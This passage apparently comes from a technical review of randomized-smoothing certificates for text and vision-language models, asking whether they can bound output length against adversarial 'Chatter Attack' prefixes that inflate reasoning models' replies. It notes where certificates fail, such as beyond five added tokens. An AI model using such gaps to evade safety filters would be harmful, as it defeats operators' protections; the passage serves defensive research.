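| Texts | Average words | Deletion rate | Normal accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
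| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

A classifier can often recognise spam from a tenth of its words, but a translator given a tenth of a sentence can't translate the rest. It would probably still pass a length test, because it would have so little to translate.

This is far from enough to protect a reasoning model against the prefixes in *Chatter Attack*. To cover 20 added tokens, q²⁰ must be above one half, so the program has to delete more than 96.5% of the prompt. A 100-token mathematics question would keep about three tokens, and the length of the reply would have little to do with the question.

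Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words and still make sense. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length. If it deletes 90% of a 200-word text, it deletes 98% of a 1,000-word text, keeping about 20 words of each. The proof is harder because an attacker who adds words also changes the rate. On four classification tasks, the average number of certified edits rose by more than 50%, and accuracy was at most about 2 percentage points lower than with earlier smoothing methods. For guarantees on output length, this approach would help most with long documents.

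### Text and pictures together

An attacker on a vision-language model can change both the image and the prompt, and separate certificates for each don't give a joint guarantee. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a joint bound by adding Gaussian noise to the image and replacing some of the added text with random tokens. They tested it on a model that judges whether an image and a caption are unsafe together.

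On average, the joint certificate covered a picture change of 3.76 with one added token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate on pictures alone. It covered an average of 3.07 added tokens. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost nothing. These averages come from 100 of 400 examples, because Delattre and colleagues left out those that no method could certify.

The low threshold also makes the results look stronger than they would be for length. The certificate guarantees only that the chance of an "unsafe" verdict stays above 0.0046%, or about 1 in 22,000. This may be acceptable for a filter that treats even a tiny chance as a warning, but it would be useless to guarantee that an output has at least a 0.0046% chance of staying within K tokens. Requiring a probability of 50% or 99% would reduce the input changes that can be certified.

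### Using the noisy system

All the smoothing certificates apply to a system that adds noise before it generates. The original model might still write 8,000 tokens for an attacked picture even if it writes only 15 for most noisy copies, because noise can disrupt a finely tuned attack. Deterministic bounds over a perturbation set apply to the original model itself.

An operator has to run the noisy system to benefit from a smoothing certificate. With median smoothing and an odd number of copies, the system could return the caption of median length. That caption would come from a degraded picture and might be worse than the original model's.

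The system also has to generate many outputs for each input. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each picture, and *CERT-ED* and *AdaptDel* used 5,000 samples of each text. The joint certificate for pictures and text used 10,000 and took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics processor. To check a length limit of K tokens, each run can stop after K + 1 tokens. With K = 1,000 and 10,000 copies, the runs could still generate about 10 million tokens per input, which would take about 35 hours at 80 tokens a second if the copies ran one after another. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

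Certifying every request would therefore waste far more computation than the attacks do, since the largest increase reported in *Chatter Attack* was 31.5-fold. An operator could instead certify a sample of inputs in advance and add noise only once to each live request. The guarantee would cover changes to the certified inputs. For other requests, the operator would have only a statistical estimate of how often certification would succeed.
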